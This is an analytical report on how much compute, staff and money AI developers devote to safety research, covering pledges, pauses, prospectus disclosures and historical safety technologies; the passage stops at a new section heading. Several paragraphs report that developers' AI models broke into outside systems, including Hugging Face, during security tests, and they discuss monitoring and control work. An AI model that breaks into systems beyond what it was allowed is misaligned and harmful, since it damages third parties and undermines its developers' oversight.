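If AI-driven projects use a quarter of the compute, safety research gets 4 percent of the compute used by other projects. AI-driven projects can't use more than half of the compute, because the safety share of the rest would then have to be negative. One possible reason safety gets a higher share of the compute in AI-driven research is that agents run fewer of the huge training jobs, which would make the total compute for that research smaller.

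Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). When compute helped safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work, and it therefore calls its figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The more compute was shared in this way, the more this choice lowers the safety share. If 10 percent of research compute served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety work would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent.

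A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer normally uses a million chip-hours a week for research, 60,000 of them for safety. If it also runs a training job of 500,000 chip-hours one week, the safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent, even though safety research still uses 60,000 chip-hours. Anthropic intends to publish these measurements regularly, which will help. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Until they do, outsiders have to trust the company's own definitions and how it classified its projects.

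According to Infobae, Anthropic adds that safety research often needs less compute than training huge frontier models. This is surely true of research that consists of reading a model's answers. But huge training runs may explain less of the low share than one might expect. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it paid for the final training of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, models that were never released and other research. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares for final training were 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent.

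If Anthropic's pattern over a year is similar, leaving out the final runs would raise a 6 percent safety share only to between 6.6 and 7.8 percent. Most of the compute goes to experiments, and the developer decides what those experiments are about. A typical capabilities experiment may still need more chips than a typical safety experiment, so 6 percent of the compute could support more than 6 percent of the projects. But safety researchers may run small experiments because they can't get the chips for large ones. The published percentages don't show whether safety researchers use little compute because they need little or because they are allotted little.

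The unit of measurement also affects the result. Denain and Wu measured spending, and they point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Experiments therefore make up a larger share of chip-hours than of calculations performed.

Other developers could publish comparable figures if they kept comparable records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company keep a database that records every job run on its chips, including the chip-hours used and details such as the user, the model and the data. In one of their example disclosures, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute, a number they made up to illustrate the format.

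### Conference papers

Published papers are easier to check because anyone can read them. One classification covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences, since 2019, except those at NeurIPS 2026. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers into four categories: AI safety; truthfulness and reliability, which includes research on explaining models; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

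Safety research made up 0.3 percent of AI research in 2019 and 1.5 percent in 2023. Its share then jumped to 4.2 percent in 2024, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2023 figure agrees with the estimate of 1 to 3 percent that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors cited that year, but that estimate is now far too low.

Part of the jump may come from the definition. The safety class covers frontier AI and misalignment, and before 2023 few university researchers had a chatbot capable enough to be useful for studying misalignment. Someone who studied how to fool an image classifier in 2019 may have been doing similar work on a system the definition excludes. The share could also have risen because researchers learned to describe ordinary work as safety research, as Ren and colleagues feared. Still, the number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999 while the total only quadrupled, and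 changes in vocabulary seem unlikely to explain most of that.

The number of other papers grew by far more in absolute terms, from 2,692 to 10,980, so there were about 11 of them for every safety paper in 2026. Some concerned truthfulness, reliability or fairness, which Bengio and his co-authors would partly count toward the one-third they demand. The 8.3 percent figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of safety research in their broad sense.

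Safety's share of published papers is probably higher than its share of the research that goes into frontier models. A developer that finds a better way to train its next model has good reason to keep the method secret, but it gives away little by publishing a paper on how to detect lying. A count of published papers therefore misses much capabilities research. It also misses safety research that appears only in reports, preprints or blog posts, but the two omissions are unlikely to cancel out.

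Interpretability had the most safety papers, with 657, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Another 298 were on resisting attacks, and 286 were on deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Only 55 were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, and only 9 were about control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. The conferences seem to be a poor place to look for control research, since much of the work on newer topics appears elsewhere.

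The classification also suggests that head counts of safety organisations miss most of the people who do safety research. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgments, so it will have missed some links, but probably not most. A typical machine-learning paper has several authors, so nearly a thousand papers imply that well over 600 people do some technical safety research, though many of them presumably spend most of their time on something else.

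### What developers choose to publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applied a similar method to three developers' websites. It covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index from 2023 onwards. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The analysis fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

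The share of Anthropic's research devoted to safety fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The decline at Anthropic surprised the analyst, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment website, which the count left out. The analysis also acknowledges that the company's product teams may have started to publish more. If a developer publishes 20 safety posts and 5 others in one year, then 30 of each the next, its safety share falls from 80 to 50 percent even though its safety output rises by half.

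OpenAI's curve is based on about six posts a year. Google DeepMind shouldn't be ranked against the other two companies, because its share counts papers in an index and theirs count posts on a company's front page, which are usually reserved for bigger news. The analysis includes warnings against this comparison and against treating every publication as equal. None of the three companies publishes most of what it learns about making frontier models more capable, so these shares are probably even less informative than those from the conferences.

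### Budgets

The demand for one-third concerns money, where the figures are poorest. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of Anthropic's share-sale prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September. The draft called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and listed safety alongside computing power and expensive staff as claims on the company's limited funds, but it didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

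The public version followed on 26 October. It mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This might count as safety spending under a broad definition. The money could be well spent, but studying AI's economic effects doesn't make an AI system less likely to help with a biological attack or escape its developer's control.

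Governments publish more spending figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a column in Mint. The column also reports that the British government provided £240 million in 2025, presumably to cover several years. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. Some of this money pays for running existing tests rather than developing new ones, so not all of it funds research.

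The British institute's budget is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so the best-funded government institute of its kind runs on less than 1 percent of what one developer spent. However, Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, so these figures compare the size of two organisations, not spending on safety and capabilities.

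Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. If a quarter of that went to research, and safety received 6 percent of the research share, as it did in one week of July 2026, safety compute would have cost about $110 million. If half went to research, it would have cost about $220 million. The research fractions are guesses, and so is the assumption that the 6 percent applied in 2025. But this rough estimate suggests that a single developer may spend more on compute for safety research than the British government spends on its entire AI Security Institute.

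Philanthropists fund safety research at universities and charities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers on safety, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These counts don't measure spending, since a paper that received a small travel grant counts as much as one that a foundation funded entirely, but they suggest that philanthropic support for this research depends heavily on one donor.

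### What 10,000 to 1 could mean

People often say that spending on AI capabilities is 10,000 times spending on safety, but the ratio depends on what is counted as spending on each.

Dividing $100 billion of industry spending by the American institute's $10 million gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1. This compares a whole industry with one small public agency and leaves out all safety spending by developers, philanthropists and other governments. Adding the British institute alone would reduce the ratio to about 1,000 to 1. The comparison can support the claim that the American government spends very little on testing AI, but it can't show how much of their own research developers devote to safety.

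The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is certainly wrong for Anthropic. One ten-thousandth of its 2025 compute bill is $733,000, which would barely pay for a few of its safety researchers, let alone their chips. Its figures for July 2026 imply that other research used about 16 times as much compute as safety research. Critics can argue that 16 to 1 is still far too high without defending a ratio more than 600 times as large.

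### One developer with six safety shares

Suppose a hypothetical developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 do research and 180 do safety research. Its size is based loosely on Anthropic, whose headcount thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Each year the developer spends $500,000 per employee, $7 billion on compute, and $12 billion in total. Half of the compute spending is for research, and 6 percent of that half goes to safety.

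The safety researchers cost $90 million and their compute costs $210 million, so the company spends $300 million on safety research. Depending on the total, it could truthfully report any of these shares:

| Total | Size of total | Safety part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,500 people | 180 people | 12% |
| Spending on research staff and compute | $4.25 billion | $300 million | 7.1% |
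| Research compute | $3.5 billion | $210 million | 6% |
| All staff | 5,000 people | 180 people | 3.6% |
| All compute | $7 billion | $210 million | 3% |
| All spending | $12 billion | $300 million | 2.5% |

The shares range from 2.5 to 12 percent, although they all describe the same company in the same year. The company would probably quote the highest figure, and a critic would quote the lowest.

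Now suppose the product becomes more popular. The company doubles the compute that serves customers, which costs another $3.5 billion, and hires 2,000 people in sales and support for $1 billion. Research is unchanged, so safety remains 12 percent of research staff, but it falls to 2.6 percent of all staff and 1.8 percent of all spending. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing even faster. In the first half of 2026 it exceeded the total for 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

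Growth also makes it risky to combine figures from different dates. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March. Dividing that number by the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September gives 2.2 percent. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees in March, the correct share would have been 3 percent.

### Comparisons that hold up

The measured shares look like this when the total stands next to each one:

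| Who counted | When | Safety share | Share of what | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai | March 2026 | At most 3.4% | All employees of four developers | Misses safety work in other teams; includes some people who aren't researchers |
| Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Its compute for AI research | Counts evenly shared work as capabilities; covers one week |
| Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 12% | Its compute for AI-driven research | The same |
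| Classification by a language model | 2019 | 0.3% | Papers at three conferences | Few frontier models existed to study |
| Classification by a language model | 2026 | 8.3% | Papers at ICLR and ICML | Misses secret capabilities research, and safety research published elsewhere |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Up to 2025 | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI | Posts on the companies' main sites | Misses Anthropic's alignment site; judges work by its title |

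In the third column, the 3.4 percent figure is safety's share of all employees at four companies, while the 6 percent figure is its share of research compute at one company, so the two can't be compared directly.

The growth in conference papers is a sounder comparison, because the same classifier applied the same definition to every year. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, but this probably matters little because the three conferences have similar safety shares. Anthropic's figures for future weeks will be comparable with its July 2026 figure if the company keeps its definitions. There is no sound way yet to rank developers by the share of their research that is on safety, because no other developer's figure uses Anthropic's definition and total.

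Anthropic can still be compared with the demand that at least a third of the AI research budget go to safety and ethical use. Suppose compute takes 80 percent of a developer's research budget and 6 percent of that compute goes to safety. Safety compute is then 4.8 percent of the budget. Even if every researcher worked only on safety, the remaining 20 percent would bring the total to 24.8 percent. A developer that devotes 6 percent of its compute to safety can't reach one-third if compute takes more than about 71 percent of its research budget.

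If compute took only half of the budget, safety would need about 61 percent of everything else to reach one-third of the total. Even if Anthropic's conservative counting missed half of its safety compute, so that the real share was 12 percent, safety would still need about 55 percent. Nothing in the staff counts suggests a share near that. Unless the July week was very unusual, Anthropic was therefore well short of one-third, however one classifies the boundary cases.

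## What developers did with their safety commitments

Promises are a better test of the argument about competition than the small share a company devotes to safety at one moment, because that share doesn't show why the company chose it. A developer says in advance what it will do, and outsiders can then see whether it keeps the promise when doing so starts to hurt its business.

If a developer decides how much to do for safety by weighing its own gains and losses, it is likely to promise freely when it won't have to act for a long time, and to keep the terms loose. It is likely to weaken a promise when keeping it would let a rival get ahead. After an accident that raises its own expected losses, it is likely to do more, starting with work that protects the company as well as the public. A developer that acts on conviction would sometimes make sacrifices for safety without pressure from an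 accident, rival or regulator.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It called this problem superintelligence alignment and hoped to solve it within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

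OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of its total compute as the company grew. According to Fortune (2024), one source said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total use doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800. Alignment would get 80 of the 1,500 units used over the four years, or 5.3 percent, on the first reading, and 20 units, or 1.3 percent, on the second. In the final year, it would get 2.5 percent of the company's compute on the first reading and 0.6 percent on the second.

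In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). Four days later, Fortune cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI had never allocated the 20 percent of compute it had promised. The team had received far less, from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Without a reserve of chips, the team had to compete with other demands for compute each quarter.

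The report is good evidence that the team at the centre of the pledge didn't get the compute, and that nobody outside OpenAI could have held the company to terms this loose. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem, not only to the new team, and expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could count. The source who complained of the vague terms also said that OpenAI could have given the team 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth, which ends in July 2027.

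Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, the co-founder who had led the group that built ChatGPT. People who resign in protest are likely to give a harsher account than those who stay. Still, the sources agreed about the compute, a more definite matter than the company's culture.

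Competition may explain why the team lost its compute, but another possible factor is that it lost Sutskever, its most senior supporter, in an internal fight. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Goldman notes that Sutskever seemed to disappear afterwards. Even if the fight contributed, a safety budget that depends on one executive's standing gives the public little protection when the company is in a hurry.

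### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first held back a product before it had a written policy on doing so. In the summer of 2022, it finished training the first Claude but kept testing it internally instead of releasing it, because Amodei feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Time estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

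The company later wrote its restraint into a Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause development if they were not ready. Amodei hoped that rivals would feel pressure to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because the company is then most tempted to continue, and the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. The strongest team in *Racing to the Precipice* also takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough.

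A developer that cared only about public safety might have made the same change, because if a rival will build the dangerous system regardless, a company that stops alone loses its influence without removing the danger. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the original promise, and one had already overtaken it in 2022. By 2026, Anthropic had far more customers to lose by keeping the promise.

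Anthropic was more cautious that spring than its new policy required, since the policy no longer promised to wait. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. The delay ran from February to June, starting in the same month as the policy rewrite. Amodei thought it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

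### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

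OpenAI then paused some of its training and accepted about 20 percent extra compute for monitoring its models. Mark Chen, its research chief, told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5 to 10 percent of compute to safety. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

The 20 percent for monitoring has little in common with the 20 percent of 2023. It pays to run a second system that watches the first while it works. This is an operating cost, although research into better monitors is safety research. If a job needs 100 chips, monitoring adds 20, or a sixth of the new total. Those chips may stop an agent from breaking into somebody's network, but they don't help anyone discover how to train an agent that wouldn't try. The cost also grows with use, whereas OpenAI set the 2023 amount once.

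Chen's figure could represent a large change or a modest one. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, and the 5 to 10 percent is a share of all its compute and went entirely to safety research, then safety gained 10 to 20 percent of research compute. If the figure is already a share of research compute, safety gained only 5 to 10 percent. If it includes the extra monitoring, some of it isn't research. Outsiders can't compare the figure with Anthropic's 6 percent without knowing what total it is a share of and which kinds of work OpenAI counted.

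The changes came soon after the accident, as the incentive argument predicts. In the invented example from the discussion of competition, a company that stood to lose $5 billion in a disaster, and lost a dollar of business for every dollar of safety work, spent $0.22 billion on safety. If an accident persuades it that a disaster would cost it $10 billion, its best safety budget rises to $0.92 billion. The loss it expects from a disaster doubles, but the budget roughly quadruples, because the company had been close to the point where safety wasn't worth buying. A company in a race can therefore increase its safety spending sharply after an accident and still spend far less than a planner would.

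Anthropic also slowed down that summer. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises after four of its models reached real outside systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's (2026) summary of the company's share prospectus. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

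### Anthropic's delay until January

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that the company would wait longer if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

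Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The first group came mainly from teams that train models or run them for customers, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It can use the new model for safety and security research as soon as it clears the model for internal use. The company can presumably keep using older models for capabilities research in the meantime, so the rule should slow that research rather than stop it.

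In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues that the industry should instead slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

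METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all that progress stopped for the six weeks of the delay and then resumed at the new speed, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far over the year as at the old speed (2 × 46/52 = 1.77). In practice, progress wouldn't stop completely, because researchers can keep improving models the company has already pre-trained. The delay may let competitors overtake Anthropic while AI development stays fast.

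### How much of this was safety research

Most of the 2026 figures combine safety research with security engineering, and some contain almost no research. For instance, Anthropic reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. This maintenance is useful and also protects the company's trade secrets, but it doesn't belong in a count of safety research.

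| Measure | Reported size | Safety research | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | All of it, if OpenAI had delivered it | None |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% extra compute | Very little | Watching models as they run |
| OpenAI's transfer, 2026 | 5–10% of compute | Depends on what OpenAI counts as safety | May include monitoring and security |
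| Anthropic's staff transfers, 2026 | Dozens of people, then more than 100 | Alignment, and new methods of monitoring | Security, and running monitors and safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | At least six weeks | Improving the next model's alignment | Protecting weights from theft |
| Anthropic's repairs, 2026 | More than 18,000 flaws | None | All of it |

The 100 people transferred are about 2 percent of the company's 5,300 employees. If a quarter of them do alignment research and the rest work on security and operations, safety research gains about half a percent of the staff. That could still matter a good deal, because Glass.ai found only 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, and the company has moved experienced engineers, who should need less training than newcomers to the field.

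The delay seems to have begun as a security measure. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic attributed a delay of more than a month to work on protecting model weights against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Amodei gave two main reasons in his essay five weeks later, theft and alignment. If these were the same delay, either the plan had grown or the company was describing it more broadly. By the incentive argument, a developer would protect its weights even if it cared nothing for the public. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of Anthropic's motives, but the company hasn't said how it will divide the six weeks between the two.

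### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is a useful source because a company can be sued for misleading investors in it. It is a less reliable guide to the company's priorities, because companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic told investors that increasingly capable models were essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, and that stronger safeguards could delay them. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also warned that it might lose ground to rivals with fewer safeguards, because its own safeguards "could slow our capability gains".

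Delay may be the most expensive safety measure for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. If it kept growing at that rate, and a six-week delay pushed all its growth back by six weeks, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. For a quarter the size of the third, that is about $2.6 billion. The real cost is probably smaller, because the company can keep selling its present models and finding new customers for them. But even a tenth of this amount would exceed the rough estimate of $110 million to $220 million for all the compute it used for safety research in 2025.

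Enforcing its own rules can also cost Anthropic money. It estimated that customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms had provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion. Many of these customers may have broken a commercial rule without endangering anybody. Still, Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so it has a financial reason not to hurry.

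Safety experiments also compete with customers for the same chips. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, most of which it must pay even if business is bad. It therefore needs new revenue, which adds to the pressure to use the chips for customers. But postponing a training run is less wasteful than it sounds, because Anthropic can use the chips for something else in the meantime.

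The benefits of safety work are less certain than its costs. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It added that other companies might not take similar measures, in which case some of the danger would remain despite its own precautions. An investor who believed this would expect a definite delay in exchange for a partial and uncertain reduction in risk, and much of that reduction would benefit people who own no shares.

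thezvi, the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that it would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. The second conclusion needed revising within five weeks, when the company announced its delay and its 14-day rule without waiting for anyone else. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A fortnight's wait for each new model slows that plan slightly but leaves it in place.

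### Incidents, conviction or image

The simplest explanation for the changes of 2026 is that accidents gave developers more to lose by being careless. OpenAI had given its alignment team far less than 20 percent of the compute when no disaster threatened, and it allocated compute to safety after its agents had attacked another company. Several developers had embarrassing failures within a few months. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October. Waiting is also less of a disadvantage when a rival is waiting, and OpenAI had halted a major release two months before Anthropic announced its delay.

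Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted his decision. This may be true of the six weeks, but a company can respond to a worse climate without having a new accident of its own. In September he had given a different reason for slowing down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. Faster progress would worry someone who sincerely feared the technology, and it would also increase the company's exposure to a disaster.

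Incidents can't explain everything Anthropic did. In 2022 it held back Claude before any scandal, when it had about 50 employees and needed money. It also held back Mythos before the break-in at Hugging Face. These delays are the best evidence of conviction, since each seems to have reduced the company's lead. But Amodei cited the Mythos delay in defence of his own record, and a chief executive defending his record will naturally leave out the times his company chose speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. This fits the record better than the view that Anthropic acts purely on principle or the view that it acts only for money.

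Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on an independent blog, argues that the delay mostly serves Anthropic's image. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. Its share price rose 15.9 percent that day, though a major stock index was also adding the company, which forced some funds to buy.

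The blog's author admits that he can't prove anybody chose the dates for effect. Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost anything it published would fall close to one or the other. If the company had wanted the delay to help sell the offering, it would have done better to promote the delay before 19 November than to leave it among the risk factors. The author also believes that Anthropic really did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous.

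The suspicion about regulators is harder to dismiss. Amodei used the essay to propose laws for frontier developers, and his company, which had just raised $81 billion, could afford the tests and waiting periods more easily than a smaller rival trying to catch up. A company that is seen to slow down voluntarily can also advise lawmakers more persuasively. OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day and asked every frontier developer to join, but according to the blog, the call included no threshold, timetable or enforcer.

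It is hard to tell whether Anthropic acts from conviction or for its image, because its strategy depends on reputation. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can improve safety even while competition for customers weakens it. But recruits can only reward practices they can see, and a company can announce a delay far more easily than it can show how its researchers used the time.

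A better test will come in January 2027. If a rival releases a stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still extends its delay because the alignment work isn't finished, that would be hard to explain with the incentive argument, especially if outside evaluators had enough access to confirm the reason. If training begins on schedule, outsiders will learn much less, because they won't be able to tell whether the work was ready or Anthropic was unwilling to wait longer.

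## What followed earlier technological fixes

AI developers adopted most of their present safeguards within the past few years, so it is too early to know what effects they will have. Of eight well-documented older technological fixes, ranging from a mining lamp of 1815 to flight software of 2017, five caused serious trouble and three did most of what people wanted.

### The miners' safety lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a naked flame can make it explode. On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy and the engineer George Stephenson each invented a lamp that could burn in firedamp without igniting the gas around it. Davy enclosed the flame in wire gauze. Gas could burn inside the gauze, but the metal carried away so much heat that the gas outside stayed too cool to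 catch fire. In January 1816 the local rector and others successfully tested Davy's lamps in a mine, as James recounts in *Safety Underground* (2015).

The lamps saved lives, but they also let mine owners work deeper seams, which held more firedamp. Some miners used a lamp mainly to check for gas buildup and worked by the better light of a candle, and they did not always notice the gas in time. A strong current of air could also drive the flame through the gauze, so the better ventilation that deep mines needed made the lamp less safe. Even a lamp that never caused an explosion put miners at risk because it was dim. Most accidents were falls of the pit wall, according to an 1866 article reprinted in The Engineer's *Lighting the way for mine safety*, and miners were more likely to be caught by one in poor light.

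In 1835, about 20 years after the invention of the safety lamp, a parliamentary committee concluded that accidents had increased. It counted 447 deaths in the pits of Northumberland and Durham in the 18 years before the lamp, and 538 in the 18 years after. James, however, reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the same coalfield fell steeply after 1815. Both can be right, because deaths rose by 20 percent and the rate per ton would have fallen if output grew by more than that.

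Neither figure shows what would have happened without the lamp. The years just before 1815 were also exceptionally bad, so the death rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The evidence supports the claim that owners took part of the benefit as extra coal instead of extra safety, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the lamp killed more miners than it saved.

The danger lasted long after the committee recognised it. In 1844 an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 people. Michael Faraday, who had helped Davy develop his lamp, went to investigate and discovered he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while someone was using a naked candle. He and the geologist Charles Lyell recommended conduits to draw firedamp out of mines and better education for miners. A political row over the cost followed, and little came of their report. According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety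 lamp*, a Royal Commission of 1879–86 still found the older lamps in many mines and called them insecure. Manufacturers then began to shield the gauze with metal bonnets, and sealed electric lamps eventually replaced flame lamps.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Many household refrigerators of the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride as the coolant. All three are toxic, and methyl chloride can also catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Two years later he showed a meeting of chemists how safe it was by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

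CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough in the air to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom can then destroy ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again and destroy thousands of ozone molecules. (The reactions over Antarctica differ in detail, but they also return the chlorine.)

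Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this damage in 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs went on sale. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, according to dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible, on 16 September 1987.

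Manufacturers then moved to compounds that did less damage to ozone, and later to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The one that replaced CFCs in most car air conditioners warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. That is about an eighth as much as the most common refrigerant CFC, so the switch reduced the warming from each kilogram of refrigerant, but demand for refrigerators and air conditioners grew greatly.

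Scientists knew that HFCs warm the climate long before governments agreed to limit them. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol and requires countries to reduce their use in stages. It should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### MTBE and the end of leaded petrol

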